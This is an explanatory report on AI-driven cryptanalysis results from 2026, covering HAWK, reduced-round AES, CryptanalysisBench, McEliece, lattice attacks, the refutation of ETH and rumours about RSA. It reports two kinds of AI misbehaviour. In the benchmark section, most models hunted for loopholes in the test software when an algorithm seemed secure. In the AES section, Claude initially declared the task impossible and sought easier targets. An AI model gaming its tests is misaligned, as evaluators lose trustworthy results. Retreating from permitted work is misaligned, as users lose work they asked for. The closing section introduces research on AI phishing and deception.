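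The model built on earlier work. Van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* (2025) that anyone who knew an unexpected symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security, but they left open whether an attacker could find one. Ludo Pulles and Léo Ducas, who invented the method in step 3, were both among HAWK's designers, so two of the main tools for attacking the scheme came from the team that built it. Saarinen notes that most of the ingredients were well known to that team.

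Straznickas and Weis found that previous attacks on this kind of problem all used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which here means replacing x with 1/x. Matthew Green concludes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and that "someone just did a much more thorough job" with known tools. He thinks AI excels at this kind of attack.

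People might soon have found the attack without AI. Cong Ling, a cryptographer at Imperial College London, wrote to NIST's mailing list that he and his colleagues had published a related method earlier in 2026, which potentially implied a faster attack on HAWK. He still called the result a historic moment and wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis".

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, weeks before publishing it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now carries a notice of the withdrawal. Doubling the key size would have repaired HAWK, but its main attraction was being smaller and faster than its rivals, and the designers judged that a repaired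 version could not compete.

Like SIKE, HAWK was a young public-key scheme that got far through NIST's process before someone found a weakness by connecting ideas that specialists already had, though the damage to HAWK was far smaller. The HAWK case supports the argument that AI will find weaknesses that too few people have looked for. It is much weaker evidence about RSA, which mathematicians have attacked for almost fifty years.

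### Seven-round AES

Anthropic's other main result is an improved meet-in-the-middle attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. This type of attack saves time by storing intermediate results.

Encrypting a message twice with DES, using two different 56-bit keys, is an example. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^112 attempts. An attacker who has two short messages and their ciphertexts can instead encrypt the first message under all 2^56 possible first keys and store the results in a table. She then decrypts the first message's ciphertext under each possible second key and looks for the result in the table. Each match gives a possible pair of keys. About 2^48 wrong pairs also match by chance, because DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, so she tests every matching pair on the second message. The total work is still about 2^57 operations, though the table is enormous.

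Attacks on seven-round AES use a table for the middle of the cipher and guess parts of the key that affect the outer rounds. In the best previous attack of this type, one stage had to look up each of 256 possible values. Claude Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. Similarly, if someone adds the same unknown amount to every number in a list, the differences between the numbers don't change, so an attacker can compare the differences without guessing the amount.

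This fingerprint, which the model named the Möbius Bridge, takes longer to compute than the old one. But with some further speedups, the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster by Anthropic's estimate, depending on how one measures the running time.

The attack is still no threat to anyone. The attacker must first persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At 16 bytes each, they total about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes, which would take more than 100,000 times the age of the universe to send at 100 gigabits a second. The attacker must then do 2^89 operations, which would take about 200 million years at 10^11 a second.

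Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, list an older seven-round attack that needs only 2^97 messages, so the new one saves computation but needs 256 times as much data. They also give the approximate cost of the best attacks on shorter versions of AES:

| Rounds | Steps |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16 |
| 6 | 2^40 |
| 7 | 2^100 |

Going from six rounds to seven multiplies the computation required by about 2^60. The AI's improvement reduces the computation by a factor of less than 2^10, and the real cipher has three more rounds. Green calls the result "a small increment in our knowledge".

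To find the attack, a researcher built software that let Claude propose and test ideas. Claude's first outputs described the task as impossible because experts had studied AES so heavily, and it kept searching for easier targets. The researcher replied with a few short messages insisting on new, publishable research. He sent only three substantive prompts over three days before Claude produced the key idea. Claude generated about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in finding and refining the attack, again at a cost of roughly $100,000. An AI that needs encouragement but little technical help can work on many ciphers at once if someone can pay for it.

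### LEA, Serpent and other early results

Anthropic also described preliminary attacks on other weakened ciphers, including one on LEA, a cipher for devices with little computing power that is part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages, or about 17 gigabytes. Anthropic says it runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, although some keys are harder to recover than others.

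The company also reports a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent-128, whereas the published work needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages. It improved attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and on the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by a factor of less than ten.

If the LEA result holds up, it is a much bigger advance than the one on AES, possibly because far fewer people had studied LEA and there was more left to find. If so, the messiness that Green and Schneier expect to protect symmetric ciphers may be less reassuring for less famous ones, whose safety margins have been tested by fewer attacks. Full LEA still has 11 more rounds than the version that Mythos Preview attacked.

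### A test with 191 tasks

Companies announce their models' successes but disclose little about how often the models fail. CryptanalysisBench measures both. Researchers at Anthropic, ETH Zurich and three other universities built it, mostly from algorithms submitted to four NIST competitions.

An AI model receives an algorithm's source code and documentation and must write a program that wins a standard security game, for example by recovering a key. Another computer holds the secrets and answers only permitted questions. The researchers then rerun the program with new secrets. In games where the program chooses between two possibilities, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by guessing about once in 800 tries.

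The tasks fall into three groups. Tier 1 has 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 algorithms, nearly all with no known practical attack. The researchers tested each Tier 2 algorithm at full strength and in three weakened versions. The third group, a challenge set, contains weakened versions of seven well-known ciphers, including seven-round AES, for which the best published attacks would take too long to run.

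Five models attempted Tiers 1 and 2. The table gives the percentage of algorithms that each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

| Algorithms | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
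| Tier 2, hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

High scores in Tier 1 may partly reflect memory, because the attacks were already public. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, allowed a fairer test because researchers published an attack on its core in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public values. The simpler of the paper's two methods needed about 109 such values. Mythos 5 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, each succeeded with 25, using a trick of their own. But no model rediscovered the paper's more powerful method, and none succeeded with 15 values.

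Between them, the models broke 14 algorithms at full strength. They broke ten of these because of programming errors in the code that the designers had supplied, and two because the specifications left out a necessary precaution. Only the other two, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design itself, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found an attack that recovers the 128-bit key from one version of SpoC, a cipher that encrypts messages and protects them against tampering. SpoC normally scrambles its internal state before doing anything else, but this version skips that step when there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. An attacker can work out the whole internal state with only two requests, the first to process an empty message and the second to process a short one. Every scrambling step is reversible, so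 the attacker can then run the cipher backwards to get the key.

KINDI is a lattice-based public-key encryption scheme whose designers published a proof that it was secure against attackers who could submit altered ciphertexts. Many such schemes block these attacks by encrypting the decrypted message again and checking that the result matches the original ciphertext. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time because they believed they had proved that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong, since slightly altered ciphertexts could lead to the same key. Its program recovered the private key by making small changes to ciphertexts and observing which ones affected the result.

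Most failures were in carrying out an attack. The models often identified the right weakness but then ran out of time. No model broke SIKE, even though Castryck and Decru had published an attack on it four years earlier. Giving a model the relevant research paper sometimes worsened its results. In one case, the model pursued the paper's computationally demanding attack and missed one requiring much less computation that it had found without help.

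When an algorithm seemed secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software, while Opus 4.8 usually conceded. Fluri and colleagues consider Tier 2 and the challenge set far from solved, though they note that some of the algorithms may have no practical attack.

Three of the paper's authors work for Anthropic, whose model ranked first. The scoring is automatic, which limits bias, but the comparison leaves out two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because their safeguards blocked the tasks. Schneier had written in June that AI wasn't advancing cryptography, but in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he described these as early results but "definitely something to watch".

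### McEliece keys broken on a laptop

McEliece hides a message by deliberately adding errors to it. The public key describes an error-correcting code that looks random, but the key's owner knows the code's hidden structure and can use it to remove the errors.

In August 2026 Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, presented an attack called HOVER, whose main shortcut came from experiments with a language model. HOVER extends a human-designed attack that extracts a set of equations from certain public keys. The useful information in those equations lies along nine or ten hidden directions, which an attacker previously had to search for. HOVER uses ordinary linear algebra to find the transformations that turn every valid equation into another valid equation, and these transformations reveal the directions.

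Saarinen tried it on challenge keys that the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had published for a contest in 2023 and 2024. The institute labelled each key with the number of bits of work that a crude brute-force attack would need. The hardest key anyone broke before the contest closed was labelled 83.

| Challenge | Time with HOVER | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 252 | 6 minutes | laptop |
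| 246 | 3 minutes | laptop |
| 240 | 3 minutes | laptop |
| 213 | 6 hours 45 minutes | server |
| 129 | 4 hours 30 minutes | server |

The key labelled 129 took much longer than the one labelled 252, so the labels are a poor guide to how well a key resists this attack. HOVER depends on the shape of the key, particularly a number called the degree. The challenge keys it broke have degrees from 9 to 11, while the smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the system, has a degree of 64. Saarinen found no threat to Classic McEliece, which became part of an international standard in 2026. The attack has lowered the estimated strength of some unusual McEliece keys. Saarinen has published the recovered secrets, so anyone can check them.

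*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the same month, may matter more for the standard version. It describes a way to tell McEliece public keys from random data, using computation that grows much more slowly with key size than that of an exponential attack. The Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* calls the result important. However, recognising a McEliece key does not let anyone read a message, and the system's security proofs do not rely on its keys looking random. Ghoshal and colleagues sketch a way to extend their method to decryption, but they could not test it from start to finish on the codes that McEliece uses. Saarinen has found neither convincing evidence that it works against Classic McEliece nor a clear refutation.

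The designers of Classic McEliece have reason to be wary of ambitious claims. The Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack uses only 2^610* (June 2026) describes a long line of enthusiastic papers about algebraic attacks. A 2002 paper called its methods an important threat to ciphers such as AES, which has still not been broken. An attack that takes 2^610 operations is also useless in practice, since guessing a 256-bit key takes far fewer.

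### Checking what an AI claims to have broken

A language model can produce convincing but false attacks faster than experts can read them. Green sees verification as the new bottleneck. In his experience, models can produce real results but are "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading".

The problem hardly arises for an attack that someone can run. Straznickas and Weis released a program that recovers a HAWK-256 key and uses it to sign a message. If HAWK's own software accepts the signature, the attack works, regardless of any doubts about the mathematics behind it. The same is true of the LEA attack, the benchmark results and the McEliece challenge keys.

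Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 operations, so people have to check the AES result by reading it. The model found its improved attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first. Green still isn't sure the speed-up is real, since working out every detail might show that the attack needs more computing resources than estimated on paper. The quantum attack on lattices that Anthropic announced in November is also impossible to run.

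Computers can do some of the checking. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, verifies every step of a proof written in it. OpenAI has used it for a theorem about the difficulty of a lattice problem. As with proofs about software, the statement being proved may itself be wrong, and Green warns that spotting this often takes an expert. Many attacks also depend on unproven assumptions about how often some step will succeed, and researchers need experiments to test these.

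AI can help with the experiments too. In June 2026 Ling and three colleagues published an attack on HAWK that would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's, because the computation it required grew only polynomially with key length. It relied on four assumptions that they considered very plausible but had not tested. Saarinen built the attack in two days with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using a few hundred prompts. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of size 8 and failed in all 51 attempts at size 16. When the size doubled, a quantity that governs the number of attempts grew about 360-fold, while the paper's estimate allowed for roughly an eightfold increase in attempts. One of the four assumptions was false, and Ling's team accepted the correction ten days after publishing.

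Saarinen did the same with the August paper that claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem related to lattices. The AI could express the algorithm in a checkable form, but not the proof, and two of the supporting steps looked wrong. Three other researchers have since proved that the algorithm does not solve the problem. According to Security Cryptography Whatever, the claim alarmed people for about a week.

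People wrote both of those mistaken papers, and ordinary review may not have caught the errors quickly. Saarinen says some conference papers are now 80 pages long, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers don't have to read. He has models from different companies check each other's work, because their training differs, and he expects conferences to start requiring proofs that a computer can check. He also thinks some of the proofs needed to defend against AI cryptanalysis may be too complex for any person to understand.

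## From mathematical result to working attack

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced several results that sounded like threats to encryption. OpenAI said it had disproved a famous assumption about how hard logic puzzles are, Google published a factoring algorithm, and Anthropic described a fast quantum attack on the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. None of these results lets anyone compute a key of the size people use, which is what "breaking" encryption means here. The results are asymptotic, which means they describe how the required computation grows as problems get larger.

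### How a faster algorithm can be slower

Suppose a scheme has keys of size n and the best known attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps. Someone then finds an attack that takes 2^(5(log2 n)^2) steps. The numbers 0.3 and 5 are arbitrary. The old attack is exponential, so doubling n doubles its exponent. The new one is quasi-polynomial, so its number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

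| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^77 | 2^320 |
| 1,024 | 2^307 | 2^500 |
| 2,000 | 2^600 | 2^601 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,229 | 2^720 |

The new attack is faster in the mathematical sense, because it takes fewer steps than the old one for every n above about 2,000. But if people use n = 256, the old attack is much faster. Larger keys wouldn't make the new attack usable either, because at an n of about 2,000 both attacks take about 2^600 steps, more than any computer could carry out.

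The scheme's designers would still have reason to worry, because someone might improve the new attack. If later work reduced the constant in the exponent from 5 to 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps at n = 256, which a well-funded attacker could carry out. Published theorems often leave this constant out. They give the cost as 2^(O((log n)^2)), where the O hides a constant that could be 1 or a million, so you can't tell from the theorem alone whether the attack is practical.

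### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

The lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 follow this pattern closely. Their main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

A lattice scheme needs a large public grid of numbers. In an unstructured lattice, every number in the grid is independent of the others. *Beyond LWE*, a survey of lattice problems, explains that structured schemes save space by letting a short list of numbers stand for a whole block of the grid. For example, the list (3, 1, 4, 2) can stand for a block with the rows (3, 1, 4, 2), (−2, 3, 1, 4), (−4, −2, 3, 1) and (−1, −4, −2, 3). Each later row is the previous one shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a 512 × 512 grid of 262,144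 numbers, but 1,024 are enough to describe it.

An attacker might exploit this regularity, and people have tried to since structured lattices entered cryptography thirty years ago. Bambury, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote in September, in *Adelic reduction of module lattices*, that the lattices had been "extremely resistant to such attempts". Some techniques worked on ideal lattices, the simplest structured kind, but did not seem to carry over directly to lattices built from two or more components. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure.

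Anthropic's algorithm uses the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, gives the algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k) log n) in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Here n is the length of the list that describes each block, k is the number of components in the lattice, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this is the quasi-polynomial growth of the imaginary example, because n^(log2 n) equals 2^((log2 n)^2).

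The speed-up therefore appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256. Their stronger versions increase k, the number of components, instead. ML-KEM's three sizes have k = 2, 3 and 4. Since k also appears in the exponent, Anthropic's attack is slower against the stronger versions, and n is still far below the size at which the attack would have an advantage. Metz reports that the attack applies only to versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA that nobody uses. Those would be versions with a far larger n.

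CIRG estimated that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, using the attack against the smallest versions of the standards as they are would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. (This figure counts operations, although the NPR report mentioned earlier gave it as a number of quantum bits.) Guessing a 256-bit key takes at most 2^256 attempts, so the attack in its present form is vastly less efficient than brute force.

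A rough calculation shows how much it would need to improve. For n = 256, (log2 n)^2 is 64. If we ignore smaller factors, a total above 2^1000 operations means that the multiplier in the exponent, which was 5 in the imaginary example, is more than 15. An attack in fewer than 2^128 operations would need a multiplier below 2, as well as a large and reliable quantum computer.

FN-DSA, a third lattice scheme that NIST has chosen, uses a different lattice problem, and its n grows as the scheme gets stronger, from 512 in the smaller version to 1,024 in the larger one. The reassurance from a fixed n of 256 therefore doesn't apply to it. Ryan considers 256, 512 and 1,024 all much too small for the attack to help, but he thinks experts should reassess the strength of all three schemes.

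Experts disagree about what happens next. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. Still, the company said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack in the near future, but leaves open whether that would make real systems easier to break. CIRG's caution seems wiser, because outside experts had known about the method for only two weeks when Anthropic published it.

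The algorithm could also turn out to be wrong. In its statement, CIRG assessed what the attack would mean but did not certify the proof. Claimed quantum attacks on lattices have proved flawed before, most recently the one from August 2026 that Saarinen examined. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that the algorithm discards information it would need, so a better proof could not fix it. Nobody had reported such a flaw in Anthropic's algorithm by 1 December.

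### Better news for unstructured lattices

Anthropic reported no faster attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. It also found no faster attack that ordinary computers could run on any mainstream lattice scheme. Three of its other papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG calls the findings "meaningful evidence" that the main unstructured schemes would resist quantum computers. These schemes are slower and send more data, but they give an attacker less regularity to exploit.

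A failed search for attacks by a very capable AI can be better evidence of security than decades of failed human attempts, but how much weight this search deserves depends on how thorough it was. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they spent on each. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how serious the attempts were.

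### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's October result concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of n on/off switches and a set of rules that each involve at most three switches. A typical rule requires at least one of three conditions: switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast enough algorithm for it would break all public-key encryption.

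Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Impagliazzo, who described the five worlds, and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps for some fixed number δ above zero. Better methods might shrink the exponent by a constant factor, but none could make it grow more slowly than n. Hundreds of papers have used ETH to argue that other problems have no fast solution.

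Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an OpenAI model found a disproof on 16 October 2026 and that the company published it ten days later. Anthropic produced a second disproof soon afterwards. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same running time for the algorithms in both disproofs, 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))). As n grows, log log n / √(log n) approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for any fixed δ > 0.

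Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's method with a tiny example. There are three switches and two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The method counts them without trying all eight:

1. The two rules share switch 2, so nobody can count the settings for each rule separately and multiply.
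2. The algorithm adds a dial, T. Wherever the second rule would use switch 2, it now uses a blend: (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. At T = 0 the puzzle is unchanged.
3. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3. The puzzle falls into two separate parts with 3 valid settings and 1 valid setting, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The count depends on T along a straight line. Its slope at T = 1 is −2, so going back to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct answer for the original puzzle.

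In a large puzzle the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm must compute its value and slopes at several dial positions. Computing the slopes takes most of the effort, because they again involve switches from different parts. OpenAI got its best running time with a different method, but both methods save only a slowly growing fraction of the work.

Dias and Lima calculated when that saving becomes worthwhile. OpenAI's paper does not state the constant in the O. If it were 2, the general algorithm would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10^32 switches. If it were 3, the puzzle would need about 10^126 switches, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Dias and Lima then traced the actual constants through one of OpenAI's proofs, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. That proof guarantees a faster running time than trying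 every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the puzzle too large for any computer to write down.

Anthropic's algorithm does better, but still not well enough to use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) compared it with the best existing methods and reduced the size at which it outperforms them to about 2^420 rules, in a favourable case with as many rules as switches. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates about 2^(8.6 billion) switches. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan could outperform existing methods below about 2^6000 switches, however much people improved its constants. By this argument, better constants could not make Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm practical, whereas they could for the imaginary attack at the start of this section. Majdoddin wrote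 the preprint with the help of Claude models.

### What the result means for encryption

Neither algorithm threatens AES. An attacker could write the search for an AES-128 key as a 3-SAT puzzle with thousands of switches, 128 for the key and the rest for the intermediate results of the encryption. Brute force has to try only the settings of the 128 key switches, because those determine all the others. An algorithm that slightly reduced an exponent in the thousands would still be far slower than brute force.

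Researchers run into the same difficulty outside cryptography. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes problems about networks that need roughly n log n switches when written as a puzzle, where n is the number of points in the network. The extra factor of log n cancels the whole saving.

RSA never depended on ETH, which is an assumption about 3-SAT. The best factoring method already takes far less than exponential time, and experts doubt that factoring is NP-complete, so we can infer little about the difficulty of factoring from whether ETH is true. Brunner and colleagues show that many conclusions that relied on ETH still hold, with slightly weaker numbers, under a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. It also remains possible that P differs from NP.

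The result is probably correct, although independent review was still in progress when Dias and Lima wrote. OpenAI checked a version of the proof in Lean. That version proves a slightly weaker running time, which is still enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead the review but warned against taking their participation as certification. Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false, while *Monotone Local Search* uses the more cautious wording that the two companies "claim to refute" it. OpenAI expects that practical improvements "will require significant further research", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

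Some researchers have already applied OpenAI's algorithm to cryptography. CIRG mentions recent "slightly subexponential" attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH and run on ordinary computers. These are separate from Anthropic's attack, and an improved version would be more worrying because it wouldn't need a quantum computer. CIRG does not estimate how much computation the attacks need or say whether anyone has verified them. If they rely on OpenAI's algorithm at its proven speed, they presumably help only with absurdly large lattices.

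### What Google proved about factoring

On 25 November, Google published six mathematics papers by Cogentic, a system of AI agents that runs on Google's Gemini 4 model. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google's researchers built the system and gave it an initial instruction, after which it worked alone. One of the papers is about factoring.

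Mathematicians describe the number of steps needed to factor a number N with the expression L_N[a, c], which stands for e raised to the power c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1−a), ignoring smaller terms. When N is very large, a has the most effect on the number of steps, which is exponential in the length of N if a is 1 and polynomial if a is 0.

The number field sieve, the best method in practice, appears to have a = 1/3 and c of about 1.9. Nobody has proved this without relying on unproven assumptions. The best fully proven result was L_N[1/2, 1], which Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved for another method in 1992. Google's paper claims a proof of L_N[1/3, 105].

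The proven exponent has therefore caught up with the one that people already expected of the sieve. The constant of 105 makes the guarantee useless for real keys, as the formula shows for RSA-2048:

| Method | Formula | Approximate steps for RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Number field sieve, expected cost | L_N[1/3, 1.9] | 2^117 |
| Lenstra and Pomerance, proven in 1992 | L_N[1/2, 1] | 2^146 |
| Google's Cogentic, claimed in 2026 | L_N[1/3, 105] | 2^6,400 |

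(The usual estimate for the sieve, 2^112, takes some of the smaller terms into account.) Google's guarantee beats the 1992 guarantee only for keys longer than about 60 trillion bits, which would fill several ordinary hard drives. The algorithm may run much faster than guaranteed, even for RSA-2048, because the proof gives only an upper limit on its running time. But the paper does not claim a practical attack. Google said it had checked the proof in Lean, though it had not yet released the files that would let others confirm this.

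### Factoring records and other attacks on RSA

A larger factoring record can also look like a breakthrough when it only reflects more computation. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* notes that somebody factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in September 2026. By the formula for the number field sieve, a 270-digit number needs only about two and a half times as much computation. Anyone who can factor the first could factor the second by renting more machines or waiting longer, so success with 270 digits would not be evidence of a new algorithm. Factoring RSA-2048 would be very strong evidence of one, because that number has 617 digits and would need nearly 90 billion times as much computation as RSA-260 with the number field sieve.

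In the same month, researchers in San Diego and Nancy described an attack that does reduce the work in special circumstances. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* says that breaking a 2,048-bit key this way takes 2^90 operations instead of 2^112. The attacker must first make a device that holds the private key apply it to billions of numbers the attacker chooses, and a service that notices these requests can block them. The attack works only on RSA without its usual padding. Some security hardware and privacy services use this unpadded form, but website certificates don't.

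Some RSA keys in real use have also become breakable without any general progress on factoring. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a page that tracks claims about RSA, describes a flaw that researchers found in 2017 in how some Infineon security chips generated keys. The flaw made the affected 2,048-bit keys practical to factor. Other RSA keys remained as strong as before, but the discovery did more immediate damage than any of the asymptotic results of 2026.

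### The rumours about RSA

Posts on the social network X had been suggesting since October that an AI company could break RSA. The rumours spread much further after Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who once worked at OpenAI, discussed them on his blog. His statements changed within a few days, and news reports often merged them.

On 24 November, Aaronson wrote in a comment that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a polynomial-time method for factoring. He did not know whether the rumours were true and thought the story might have changed as people passed it on. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), he later crossed out the comment and asked people not to cite him as confirming the rumours. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) adds that he felt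 almost sure AI labs were keeping findings to themselves, but that by his own account these were far from a fast factoring method.

In a full post on 25 November, he predicted that some of the new algorithms coming from AI "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". America 2.0 quotes him as "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells in that area". He was "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were.

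On 27 November, he wrote a post that imagines a phone call from a financial journalist. In it, he said he now had specific information that the companies would soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". He said he had no specific information about more dangerous discoveries, but felt he had to take those rumours seriously.

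Headlines mostly repeated "virtually certain" and left out the rest. Elon Musk then said he had heard "from a few people" that a leading AI company had cracked RSA-2048. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, said he had heard of three breakthroughs, one each in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE (a lattice problem).

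Three days after Aaronson's last post, Anthropic published an attack on some versions of Ring-LWE. The attack fits his description of a theoretical breakthrough that endangers no deployed system, and it matches one of the three rumours from Ledger. Anthropic had been sharing drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government since 16 November, so news of it could easily have leaked and become exaggerated. Such a leak is the most likely explanation for at least part of the story, but it doesn't account for the rumours about factoring and elliptic curves.

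The claims had very different support by 1 December 2026:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A quantum attack on structured lattices that is useless at present sizes | Published by Anthropic; CIRG has assessed its consequences |
| 3-SAT algorithms that refute ETH | Published by OpenAI and Anthropic; Lean has verified a version of OpenAI's proof |
| Attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's algorithm | Reported by CIRG, without a cost |
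| A better proven limit on the cost of factoring | Published by Google; Lean files not yet released |
| A fast way to factor RSA keys | Rumour |
| A fast attack on elliptic curves | Rumour |

Even if the factoring rumour were true, RSA might survive for a while. "Polynomial time" means only that the cost is at most some fixed power of the key's length in bits, and everything depends on which power. In ilsoftware.it's example, an algorithm takes n^10 steps for an n-bit key. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 41 million years to factor RSA-2048. The table compares that algorithm with the best known method and with one that takes n^5 steps:

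| Key length in bits | Best known method | n^10 steps | n^5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^80 | 2^100 | 2^50 |
| 2,048 | 2^112 | 2^110 | 2^55 |
| 4,096 | 2^144 | 2^120 | 2^60 |

The n^10 algorithm would be one of the great discoveries in mathematics, but it would barely improve on existing attacks against RSA-2048. The n^5 algorithm would factor the same key in about four days at 10^11 steps a second. Using longer keys would not be a practical defense against it, because doubling the key length would multiply the attacker's work by only 32, and restoring 112 bits of security would take keys of about 5.5 million bits.

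A company that had a practical method could prove it without revealing how it worked by publishing the two prime factors of an unsolved challenge number the size of an RSA-2048 key. Anyone could multiply the factors to check them. Nobody had published such factors by 1 December, but a method could still exist. A company might keep quiet while others replaced their keys, and a thief or a spy agency would have even stronger reasons to do so.

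## What experiments show about AI obtaining secrets from people

Researchers can't ethically trick strangers into revealing working passwords, so experiments on AI deception instead measure clicks on links, personal details typed to a chatbot, made-up passwords, donations and changes of opinion. All of these are evidence about whether AI could "break encryption" by getting a secret from its owner, but a click or a changed opinion is much weaker evidence than a password.

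### Passwords for chocolate

People gave passwords to strangers long before AI could be used to obtain them. In 2004, surveyors for a London computer-security trade show offered office workers at Liverpool Street station a chocolate bar for their passwords, and about 70% agreed. Psychologists in Luxembourg later asked more than 1,200 passers-by for their passwords. About 30% revealed a password when they were given chocolate afterwards, and about 44% when they were given it first.

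Nobody tested the passwords people gave in the surveys, so we don't know how many were real. Some people may have made one up to get the chocolate. The surveys still provide a rough baseline. If an AI gets passwords from 40% of people who have little reason to protect them, it may be doing no better than a surveyor offering chocolate.

### Clicks on personalised emails

In most experiments on AI deception, researchers send people phishing emails and count how many click a link. Those who click haven't revealed their passwords yet, because they would still have to type them into a fake login page.

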